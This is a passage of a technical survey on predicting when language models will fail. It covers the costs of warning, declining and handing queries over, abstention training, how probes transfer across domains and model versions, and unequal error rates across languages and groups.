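A warning lets the user see the answer and decide whether to check it. This example uses invented losses to show when warning is better than declining. As before, an error counts as a loss of 100 and declining as a loss of 30. A check by the user counts as a loss of 5 and catches half of all errors. An error that the user catches adds no further loss.

If every warned user checks, the average costs at risk $r$ are

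$$\text{answer: }100r,\qquad \text{warn: }5+50r,\qquad \text{decline: }30.$$

Warning has a lower expected loss than answering plainly when the risk $r$ is above 10% ($5+50r<100r$), and a lower expected loss than declining when $r$ is below 50% ($5+50r<30$). On the station question, the expected loss is 40 for a plain answer, 30 for declining and 25 for a warning, so the deployer should warn.

If only one user in five checks, the other four still bear the full cost of an error, so a warning costs $0.2(5+50r)+0.8(100r)$, or $1+90r$. The deployer should then decline when the risk is about 32% or higher. A warning on the station question would cost 37, so declining is better.

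| Users who check after a warning | Answer plainly | Warn | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | below 10% | 10% to 50% | above 50% |
| Half | below 10% | 10% to 37% | above 37% |
| One in five | below 10% | 10% to 32% | above 32% |
| None | below 30% | no benefit | above 30% |

A warning is worthwhile only when the risk of error is high enough to justify the effort of a check. The number of users who check doesn't change this threshold, because users who ignore a warning neither gain nor lose by it. If the effort of a check counts as 5, the harm from an error counts as 100, and a check has a 50% chance of catching an error, then checking is worthwhile when the risk is above 5/50, or 10%.

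The value of warnings depends on how many users check. On the 1,000 queries in the earlier table, the best mix of answering and declining costs 18,000. Adding warnings lowers that to 16,000 if everyone checks, but only to 17,800 if one in five does. Evidence on how many users check therefore matters for choosing the threshold.

The example leaves out users who reject a correct answer because of the warning. Including them would make each false alarm more harmful and raise the risk of failure at which warnings become worthwhile.

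### When failures are rare

Most warnings can be wrong even if the predictor is fairly good. Suppose the model fails 100 of 1,000 queries, and a predictor flags 70% of the failures and 20% of the successes. It flags 70 queries that fail and 180 that succeed, so only 28% of its 250 flags are right. If a better model fails only 20 queries and the predictor keeps the same two rates, it flags 14 failures and 196 successes, so under 7% of its flags are right.

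| | 100 failures in 1,000 | 20 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 70 | 14 |
| Successes flagged | 180 | 196 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 6.7% |
| Cost if every flagged user checks | 1,250 | 1,050 |
| Cost of errors that the checks catch | 3,500 | 700 |

The last two rows use the costs from the previous example. The checks save much more than they cost with 100 failures but less than they cost with 20, and in the second case the deployer would do better to remove the warnings.

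When a model improves, warnings are therefore less likely to be right unless the predictor improves too. For 28% of its flags to still be right with only 20 failures, the predictor would have to flag fewer than 4% of successes instead of 20%. A developer who looks only at AUROC wouldn't notice the problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, and this predictor's is 0.75 for both models.

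A calibrated predictor would help, because its risk estimates should fall as the model improves. Fewer queries would then exceed the 10% threshold, and many of the unhelpful warnings would disappear. But this only works if the developer recalibrates the predictor on the new model's results.

Failures are still common on some tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex failed 65% of the tasks in the coding test by Kaddour and colleagues. A predictor with the same two rates would be right in 87% of its flags there. So warnings before long agent tasks may be more believable than warnings before everyday questions, although the forecasts in that test ranked tasks less well than this hypothetical predictor would.

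### Leaving the decision to the model

A deployer could also tell the model what errors cost and let it decide whether to answer. In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models abstain more as errors become more expensive. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points, which the prompt stated. At confidence $c$, answering earns $c-(1-c)\lambda$ on average, so a model should answer only if

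$$c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

To justify answering, a model needs 50% confidence when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, about 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. But the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even on a very hard exam that they mostly failed. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

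Applying the rule from outside the model worked better. Wang and colleagues abstained on each model's behalf whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. On the hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models they report. GPT-5-mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every score was still negative, so never answering would have scored higher. The rule can't make up for confidence that is far too high, so deployers would need to recalibrate the confidence first.

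Developers can also train models to abstain. The usual approach rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions a reward in between. Such training often lowers the error rate, but the drop is hard to interpret because the model may have become better at answering questions as well as at declining those it would get wrong.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects. They compared TruthRL, a method of this kind, with a filter that withholds the original model's least confident answers, and set the filter to answer the same share of questions. At coverage $c$, the selective risk is

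$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter declines 30 questions, including 24 of those 40. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If a trained model declines equally well but also corrects 7 more answers than it spoils, it makes 9 errors, or 13%. The improvement over the filter comes entirely from better answering, but someone who saw only the error rates might think the model had learned to recognise its limits.

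The real results, published in October 2026, were similar. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong. For a filter based on agreement among several sampled answers, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL's advantage came from answering better, which lowered its error rate by about 5 percentage points on average. A simpler filter based on word probabilities reached only 59.5%, so trained abstention can look much better at declining if researchers compare it with a weak filter.

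Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and added a filter afterwards. With a probe as the filter, the average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage. That advantage came from one reasoning model, and TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models. The filter's clearer benefit is that a deployer can change coverage at any time by moving the threshold. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

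Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of control in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained Qwen3-14B with prompts that stated how confident it had to be before answering. When they raised the required confidence from 65% to 85%, the share of trivia questions it answered fell by only about 2 percentage points. One possible reason is that this training, too, rewards a response only relative to others for the same query. If all the responses are answers, a higher penalty for errors lowers every reward equally, so the model can learn from the penalty only when it abstains in some of them.

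Their separate answer selector is a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. Compared with the original model's recalibrated confidence, it raised coverage on trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on a second set of factual questions, it scored slightly worse than never answering, so its thresholds did not carry over reliably.

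Both of these comparisons select answers after the model has generated them. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the decision before the first word. For each question, it compares the model's score for the most likely word that would begin an answer with its score for the most likely word that would begin an admission such as "I don't know". The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81 across ten models, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

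A small part of the network, typically about 5% of the components the researchers examined, seemed to drive the decision. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and later ones pushed against it, often too weakly. When the researchers trained a small separate classifier on these components' activations, its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own preference. These questions had no valid answer or lacked necessary information, so the results may not apply to questions like the one about the station, which has an answer that the model only sometimes gets right. But the results give another reason to let a separate predictor decide, in this case before the model writes anything.

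### Handing the query over

Deferral can spare the user both the warning and the refusal. The deployer passes a risky query to a stronger model or a person, and the user gets that answer instead. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for two classifiers in sequence. If the first has a chance $p_1$ of being right and the second a chance $p_2$, and calling the second costs $c$ on a scale where an error costs 1, the deployer should hand over when

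$$p_2-p_1>c.$$

A low $p_1$ is therefore not enough to justify handing over. Suppose calling a larger model costs 0.1. The first model has a 60% chance of answering the station question correctly, and if the larger one has a 65% chance, handing over isn't worthwhile. On another question, the chances might be 75% and 98%, which would make handing over worthwhile. A deployer who looked only at the first model's risk of failure would hand over the station question first.

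Jitkrittum and colleagues found that the first model's confidence is a good guide to when to hand over a query if the second model is about equally reliable on all queries, for example because it is nearly always right. Confidence works poorly if the second model is a specialist, because many difficult queries may be outside its specialty. Relying on confidence also wastes calls to the second model on examples with wrong or random labels, where it can do no better than the first.

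Advance prediction is useful here because a deployer can estimate each model's chance of success before running either. Having to run the second model to find out how confident it was would wipe out most of the saving. The routers that Lugoloobi and colleagues built from probes made their predictions in advance, though the savings depended heavily on the queries.

The deployer can also hand a query over to a person. In the cost example, suppose a human expert always answers correctly and costs 20. Handing over is then always cheaper than declining, which costs 30. If every warned user checks the answer, the deployer should answer plainly when the risk of error is below 10%, warn when it is between 10% and 30%, and hand over when it is higher. If only one in five warned users checks, the deployer should hand over once the risk reaches about 21%.

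An overall error rate can hide where the errors in such a system come from. Suppose the first model answers 70% of queries with a 5% error rate, and the second answers the rest with a 20% error rate. The first then answers 3.5% of all queries wrongly and the second 6%, for a total of 9.5%. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that some existing guarantees for routing don't measure each stage's contribution. A deployer would need the separate figures to know which threshold to tighten.

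Experts also have limited time. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), each query sent to an expert joins a queue and can delay later ones. The cost of handing over includes that delay, so the best threshold depends on the backlog, and queries with the same predicted risk can call for different actions. If the queue is empty, the expert in the example might cost 20, and the station question is worth handing over. If a long queue raises the cost to 45, even a plain answer costs less, at 40.

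Saketos and colleagues also show how handing queries over affects what the system can learn. In their setting, the deployer finds out whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the query. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, but its first three reviewed answers are all correct, which has a 22% chance of happening. A system that relies on the average so far will estimate its accuracy at 100%, stop sending such queries to experts and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which starts at zero and rises only as reviews accumulate. It sends more queries to experts at first, and fewer once there is evidence that the model can handle them.

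## Whether failure predictors work in new domains

Developers usually test a failure predictor on queries held back from its training data. This shows how well it handles queries like those it was trained on, but users of a deployed assistant will also ask other kinds of questions. Researchers describe queries that differ in kind from the training data as "out of distribution".

Suppose a deployer trains a predictor on graded questions about when railway stations closed. Four kinds of change may follow:

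- New questions of the same kind: users ask about stations that were not in the training data.
- A new dataset in the same domain: the questions come from another source, such as a newspaper quiz, with different wording and a different share of hard questions.
- A new domain: users ask for something else, such as the average speed of a train given its timetable.
- A new model version: the questions stay the same, but a different model answers them.

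Any of these can distort the predictor's ranking of queries, its probabilities, or both. Rescaling can correct the probabilities, but if the ranking is no longer reliable, the predictor usually needs retraining.

### An early test with reading questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang studied this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), before chat assistants were common. Their model, a version of BERT, answered questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. They trained it on the SQuAD dataset and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five unfamiliar datasets, such as questions about news articles. The system could decline questions, and the aim was to answer as many as possible while getting 80% of the answers right.

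The simplest confidence score was the model's probability for its chosen phrase. This score worked well on SQuAD but was too high on unfamiliar questions, so the system answered too many of them. The researchers therefore trained a separate classifier to predict whether each answer was right. Its seven inputs were the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
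|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The second training dataset was always different from the unfamiliar dataset used in the test. Both classifiers had the same number of training examples, so the improvement from 53.7% to 56.1% came from the variety of the data rather than the amount. The gain is small compared with the 19 points that still separate the better classifier from a perfect ordering.

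A deployer might instead decline every question that looks unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues considered this too cautious, because models often answer a fair number of them correctly.

The classifier can't warn users in advance because it needs the answer's length and probabilities. But a predictor that does warn in advance could also be tested this way, by training it on one or two kinds of data and then testing it on another that the developer has never used.

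### From trivia to cities, medals and sums

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran the most direct test of advance warnings. They trained probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the probes without retraining on five other question sets: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, which country won an Olympic event, simple arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and GSM8K word problems. No set was multiple choice, so lucky guesses were rare.

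For comparison, the researchers trained an assessor on the same trivia questions, using logistic regression on OpenAI's text embeddings. The table gives both predictors' AUROCs for two of the models and their average over all six.

| Test questions | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, text | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.1 8B, text | Six models, probe | Six models, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
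| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Birth years | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

On new trivia questions, the text assessor beat the probe for five of the six models. A developer who tested only on trivia would usually have chosen the assessor, but on average it was clearly worse than the probe on cities, birth years and arithmetic. On arithmetic, five of the six assessors scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the sums the model got wrong as safer than the ones it got right.

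Making the assessor more powerful widened the gap between trivia and birth years. When the researchers replaced logistic regression with boosted decision trees, which can fit more complicated patterns, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 on trivia but fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on birth years.

A model's stated confidence doesn't need to be trained on a particular domain, but it was a weak predictor of failure nearly everywhere, with averages between 0.54 and 0.63. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence reached 0.91 and beat the probe.

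No method did well on GSM8K, where the best score for any model was about 0.60. Training the probe on more trivia questions didn't help. But the six models solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, while Yang and colleagues tested three models similar in size to the smaller ones here, and those solved 93% to 96%. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't use prompts designed for reasoning, so their models probably wrote out little or no working. The result shows that a trivia probe can fail on word problems answered this way, but it is weaker evidence about models that work through the steps.

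The researchers also tested whether a threshold chosen on trivia still worked elsewhere. For Ministral 8B on city questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, but with the trivia threshold it classified only 50% of questions correctly. A probe and threshold fitted to city questions reached 77%. These percentages seem to weight right and wrong answers equally, in which case 50% is no better than guessing.

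Scores may shift between datasets, so a predictor can still rank queries well in a new domain while its old threshold becomes useless. Suppose the deployer warns users about any query that scores below 0. On trivia, successes typically score 2 and failures −2, so the threshold works. If successes on city questions score 5 and failures 1, the ranking is still perfect, but no user sees a warning. The deployer could fix this by moving the threshold to 3, but would need some graded city questions to discover the problem.

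### Probabilities from the wrong domain

Yang and colleagues tested transfer more widely, again using only the query. They trained a separate probe on each of seven datasets, covering factual questions, mathematics and general exams, and tested every probe on all seven. They compared each probe's predictions with the model's success rates using the Brier score, where lower is better. The table shows some of the results for gpt-oss-20b, including those for the hard AIME problems and the obscure SimpleQA questions.

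| | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average success rate | 65% | 4% | 96% | 96% | 69% |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.151 |
| Probe trained on GSM8K | 0.257 | 0.863 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.125 |
| Probe trained on MATH | 0.227 | 0.803 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.253 |
| Random scores | 0.264 | 0.301 | 0.320 | 0.306 | 0.237 |

Probes trained on GSM8K or MATH performed almost as well on the other dataset. But the MATH probe did worse than random scores on AIME, another set of math problems. A shared subject is evidently not enough for a probe to transfer if the new problems are much harder.

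The worst results came from using mathematics probes on SimpleQA. The model solves 96% of GSM8K problems and only 4% of SimpleQA questions. A predictor that gave every SimpleQA question a 96% chance of success would have a Brier score between 0.84 and 0.88. The GSM8K probe scored 0.863, so it did about as badly as if it had assumed the success rate from its training data. A user would see "96% likely to be correct" on questions that the model almost always gets wrong.

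The probe might still have ranked SimpleQA questions reasonably well, and the AUROCs from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues are better evidence on that point.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from trivia to mathematics, depended heavily on the model. For gpt-oss-20b, the trivia probe did slightly better on GSM8K than the probe trained on GSM8K itself. For Qwen3-8B, the trivia probe did much worse, scoring 0.241 on GSM8K compared with 0.038 for the GSM8K probe. Developers therefore can't assume that good transfer in one model will hold in another.

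Training a probe on a mixture of domains helps it predict failures in those domains. On Olmo-3-7B, a single probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K scored 0.115 and 0.037 on them (lower is better), almost as good as the 0.110 and 0.036 of the two specialised probes. The combined probe beat both specialised probes on AIME but did worse than either on MMLU, a set of general exam questions.

### Detectors that read the finished answer

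Much of the other evidence on transfer concerns hallucination detectors, which judge an answer after the model has written it, so this evidence applies only indirectly to advance warnings. A finished answer gives a detector more information, but it also adds features that can change between domains, such as length and style.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of three tasks in which models must rely on material supplied in the prompt: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. One leading detector, ReDeEP, had an AUROC of 0.73 on the whole dataset for answers from Llama-2 7B, but only 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40 on the separate tasks.

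The overall score is higher because the tasks differ in how often the model fails. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-prose answers, compared with about half of its other answers. The researchers built a rule that flags every data-to-prose answer and nothing else, and it had an AUROC of 0.71. That is nearly as good as a detector that uses the answer and the model's internal states. The rule needs only the prompt, so it could warn users in advance.

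Five kinds of detector tuned on RAGTruth had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55 when tested on SQuAD, about the same as guessing. Simple linear probes did as poorly as the more elaborate methods.

Even the choice of method may not carry over to a new domain. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 ways of scoring uncertainty on four tasks and three older open models. They ranked the methods for each model and task, then measured how well pairs of rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

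When the task changed and the model stayed the same, the average agreement between rankings of the methods was 0.09 to 0.13. At that level, two methods keep the same order about 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A developer who picked the best method on one task would have learned almost nothing about which to use on another. Most of these methods need no labelled training data, so the problem isn't limited to trained classifiers.

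Methods that measure how unusual a query or answer looks did especially badly. Two of them ranked among the five worst in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. This supports the earlier objection to declining every unfamiliar question, because an answer can be wrong without looking unusual.

A third comparison, *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is less discouraging. It tested probes trained on 19 types of features from inside the model, using seven datasets of short answers. The probes performed worse on a new dataset with the same format, and worse still when the format changed, for example from open questions to multiple choice. The raw activations and attention patterns that worked best on familiar data lost much of their advantage. Some more compact features, such as the ten highest word probabilities, kept more of their predictive power.

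The team then used probes trained on these short answers to judge single claims in longer texts about books, cities, inventions and other subjects. On average, the better probes were about as good as methods that need no training, including some that generate five answers per query. But on some subjects they performed close to chance.

### Why transfer fails

One likely cause is that a predictor learns a cue that happens to accompany failure in its training data. RAGTruth's data-to-prose prompts contain JSON, a data format. Dubanowska and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify these prompts perfectly from the model's activations. A detector could therefore do well on RAGTruth by recognising JSON, but that would not help it on SQuAD, where no prompt contains JSON.

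Cues may also explain why trivia probes worked on other factual questions. Among Mistral 7B's right answers to the birth-year questions, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, while those about the actor Jim Carter had some of the lowest scores. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" also tended to score lower than questions they answered wrongly. So the trivia probe may partly measure how familiar a person or place is to the model. This would help it predict failures on questions about cities and birth years, but not on a GSM8K problem about how many hair clips Natalia sold, because her name doesn't affect whether the model can do the sum.

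Research on detecting deception supports this account by analogy. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) broke a model's activations down into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. The components a probe relied on most seemed to reflect surface features of its training examples. When they kept only a small set of components that transferred, the probe did almost as well on new datasets as one trained on them. Finding that set without labels from the new dataset is harder. A language model that read examples and picked promising components closed 78% of the gap on one dataset but only 25% on another.

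A second possible cause is that models represent recall and reasoning along different directions in their activations. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, where the first is lower when the model is about to get a fact wrong and the second is lower when it is about to get a word problem wrong. A probe trained on trivia would put all its weight on the first number, so its score wouldn't change when a word problem became too hard, even though the second number would be lower.

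Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found some evidence that a probe trained in one domain may not work in another. The directions they fitted to their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, except those for cities and birth years. On the math word problems in GSM8K, a probe trained on trivia classified 50% correctly, while one trained on GSM8K classified 65% to 67% correctly. The activations therefore contained some information about the word problems that the trivia probe missed.

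The two explanations overlap, because directions can also differ when each probe has learned a different cue. The trivia probes did well on simple arithmetic, so there is no simple split between facts and numbers. Models may recall short sums much as they recall facts but need several steps for word problems, though the results don't settle this.

### Predictors that did transfer

Failure predictors can transfer well within a domain. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that a probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well for deciding when to abandon problems in OlympiadBench, a much harder set of mathematics problems, as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer from hard problems to easy ones worked slightly less well. The probe reads activations while the model is reasoning, so it uses some of the model's working, which isn't available to a predictor that runs in advance.

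For code, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also reports that probes still performed well above chance when moved between two benchmarks. Sometimes they beat the best probe trained on the new benchmark.

Other results for code are more mixed. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) trained probes to find lines that need fixing in finished programs. They measured skill on a scale where 0 means no better than always predicting the average and 1 is perfect. With similar programs in the training data, the skill was about 0.2. When they left the test dataset out of training, their larger probe scored 0.06 or less on each of four datasets of GPT-4o's code.

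A probe trained only on code could still partly rank ordinary prose by how likely it was to contain hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.72. Its probabilities did not carry over, because they were too high and its skill was still only 0.07 after rescaling on graded examples of prose.

Among methods that predict failure before the model answers, trained self-assessment has the best evidence of transfer between domains. The models that Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained on science questions also made useful decisions about mathematics and programming, although training on mathematics transferred less well to science. Self-assessment may transfer better than probes because the training adjusts the whole model, which can use all of its information about a query, whereas a probe uses only the few directions it learned. This explanation is uncertain because none of these studies compared the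 two methods on the same change of domain with the same model and training data.

Failure predictors may also transfer better for larger models. In the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, predictors for Llama 3.3 70B were useful on the most pairs of training and test datasets. It was the only model of that size they tested, so its size may not be the reason.

### When the model changes

An outdated text assessor still runs after a model update, but developers can't simply reuse a probe on a new model. The probe's weights apply to numbers at particular positions in the old model's activations, and the numbers at those positions may represent something else in the new model.

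The choice of method may carry over better than the predictor itself. In Agnimo and colleagues' comparison of 46 methods, the rankings agreed more when the model changed than when the task did. Between models, the agreement was 0.71 for long factual answers and 0.66 for short ones, so about 85% of pairs of methods kept their order. It was only 0.34 for answers based on supplied documents and 0.30 for questions about things that don't exist. On the documents, answer length was the best predictor for Llama-2 13B, with an AUROC of 0.75, while other methods did best for Mistral 7B.

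Small changes in settings seem to matter less. When Yang and colleagues cut Olmo-3-7B's sampling temperature to a quarter of the recommended value, the trivia probe's Brier score rose from 0.110 to 0.132. Changing how long a model reasons can have a larger effect, as Lugoloobi and colleagues found on some mathematics problems.

These comparisons are between different models or settings. None tests the same predictor before and after a real product update, which might improve a model's performance in one subject and accidentally worsen it in another. Deployers will therefore have to measure for themselves how updates affect a predictor.

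### A test for deployers

A deployer can estimate how a predictor will handle unfamiliar queries by leaving out whole domains, one at a time. For the local history assistant, the domains might be railway stations, notable residents, parish boundaries and population sums. The test has six steps:

1. Collect graded queries from every domain and sort them by domain.
2. Set one domain aside. Train the predictor on the others, and use only those to choose its layer, features and threshold.
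3. Test it on the missing domain, recording its AUROC, its calibration and the share of failures that the chosen threshold catches.
4. Repeat until every domain has been the missing one, and keep the results separate.
5. Run the same test on simple baselines, such as prompt length, a basic linear probe and a rule based on the type of task.
6. After each model update, grade the new model's answers to the same queries and run the test again.

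Keeping the results separate prevents the mistake that made ReDeEP look good on RAGTruth. The baselines show whether a complicated predictor is worth having. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing predictors with both simple rules and linear probes, and testing them on a dataset not used for tuning.

Suppose the predictor has an AUROC of 0.78 when the deployer splits all the queries at random into training and test sets. When the deployer instead leaves each domain out of training and tests on it, the AUROC is 0.74 for stations and 0.72 for residents, but only 0.53 for population sums, where prompt length alone reaches 0.66. The deployer could expect useful warnings on new factual subjects. For sums, the deployer would do better to use prompt length or add graded sums to the training data.

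Extending a failure predictor to a new domain may not take many graded examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 questions, and Srey and colleagues saw only modest gains beyond 128 to 256. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets with plenty of both right and wrong answers. If a model fails only 5% of the time, the deployer would need to grade about 1,600 queries to get 80 failures, half of a 160-question set.

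The number of failures also limits how precise the test is. With 300 queries and 30 failures, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. The deployer could conclude very little from a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 after an update, but a fall to 0.50 would be a good reason to turn the warnings off until the predictor has been retrained.

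## Unequal error rates and deliberate manipulation

Testing a predictor on each subject separately shows which subjects it handles badly, but two people who ask about the same subject can still get warnings of very different quality. An outsider can also deliberately distort the predictor's scores by altering the input, and the company running the system can distort them to create an excuse for refusing service.

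### When declining helps some users more than others

Suppose the local history assistant receives 800 questions in English and 200 in Welsh, and declines any question with a low predicted chance of success. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | English | Welsh | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Right if the model answers everything | 640 (80%) | 120 (60%) | 760 (76%) |
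| Questions answered after declining some | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Right among those | 570 (95%) | 65 (65%) | 635 (91%) |
| Declined questions the model would have got right | 70 of 200 | 55 of 100 | 125 of 300 |

Overall accuracy rises from 76% to 91%, but the gap between English and Welsh grows from 20 percentage points to 30. The predictor catches 130 of the 160 errors in English but only 45 of the 80 in Welsh. Welsh speakers also get answers to only half of their questions, and the model would have answered most of the others correctly.

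An overall calibration test could miss this. If the predictor gives every answered question a 91% chance of success, it is well calibrated on average, but its estimate is 26 points too high for Welsh.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found such widening gaps on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. In one task, a classifier decided whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst.

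In another task, judging hair colour from photos, declining more cases lowered the worst group's accuracy. Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Declining low-confidence cases removes margins near zero. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve and 80% are positive, meaning the model is right 80% of the time. Declining every case within one standard deviation of zero raises accuracy to 93%. If only 40% are positive, the same rule lowers accuracy to 32%, because more of the remaining margins lie far below zero than far above it.

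A comparison from the same paper lets a deployer check whether declining favours some groups. The comparison keeps the total numbers of right and wrong answers given but spreads them across groups at random. In the example, the assistant gives 635 of its 760 possible right answers and 65 of its 240 possible wrong ones. At those rates, Welsh speakers would get about 100 right answers and 22 wrong ones, an accuracy of 82% instead of 65%. The classifiers that Jones and colleagues tested also fell well short of this comparison for the worst group.

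The gaps mostly closed when the researchers trained the classifiers to do as well as possible on whichever group had the worst results. This training requires group labels, which a deployer may not have.

A deployer could instead set a separate threshold for each group to keep every group's error rate within the same limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method with this kind of guarantee, but warns that groups with more errors will get fewer answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls handing uncertain cases to people "far from a neutral fix" because uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. So deployers have to monitor both how often each group gets an answer and how often those answers are wrong.

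### Differences between languages

The best recent evidence on language models comes from *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 25 models fine-tuned to choose from a list of options, such as which tool to use, and to give each option a probability. They asked each model the same questions in 14 languages. For each model, they set a confidence threshold at which 95% of accepted answers in English were right, then applied it to the other languages.

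| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence from English | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 points | −1.8 points | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 points | −3.9 points | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |

Confidence fell less than accuracy, so the English threshold let through too many errors. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10%.

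Moving the threshold solves only part of this problem. Adjusting it with 200 labelled questions per language returned accuracy on new questions to 94.7% on average. But confidence separated correct from incorrect answers less well in Tamil (AUROC 0.85) than in English (0.90). Reaching 95% accuracy therefore meant accepting only 60% of answers in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

Choosing a different model may help more. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, and the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Deployers should also be careful about how they translate their tests. On a reading test, the accuracy gap between English and Tamil was 15.3 points when people translated it but only 6.2 when a language model did.

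These models were too confident outside English, but *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3 was more often underconfident in other languages. In English, its average confidence was 23.8 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but in most other languages the gap was only 6.3 points. A deployer therefore can't apply one standard correction to every model.

The prompt can also affect how error rates differ between languages. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) found that several multilingual models wrongly declined more solvable mathematics problems in French and Greek than in English when told that some problems might be unsolvable. Without that hint, two Qwen3 models wrongly declined fewer in Greek than in English.

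Sending uncertain queries to a larger model can also treat languages unequally. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, ranked queries in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu by a small model's confidence and sent the half with the lowest confidence to a larger model. In one test, the share sent differed by 30 percentage points between languages. English had the lowest share in five of nine tests, and Bangla in three.

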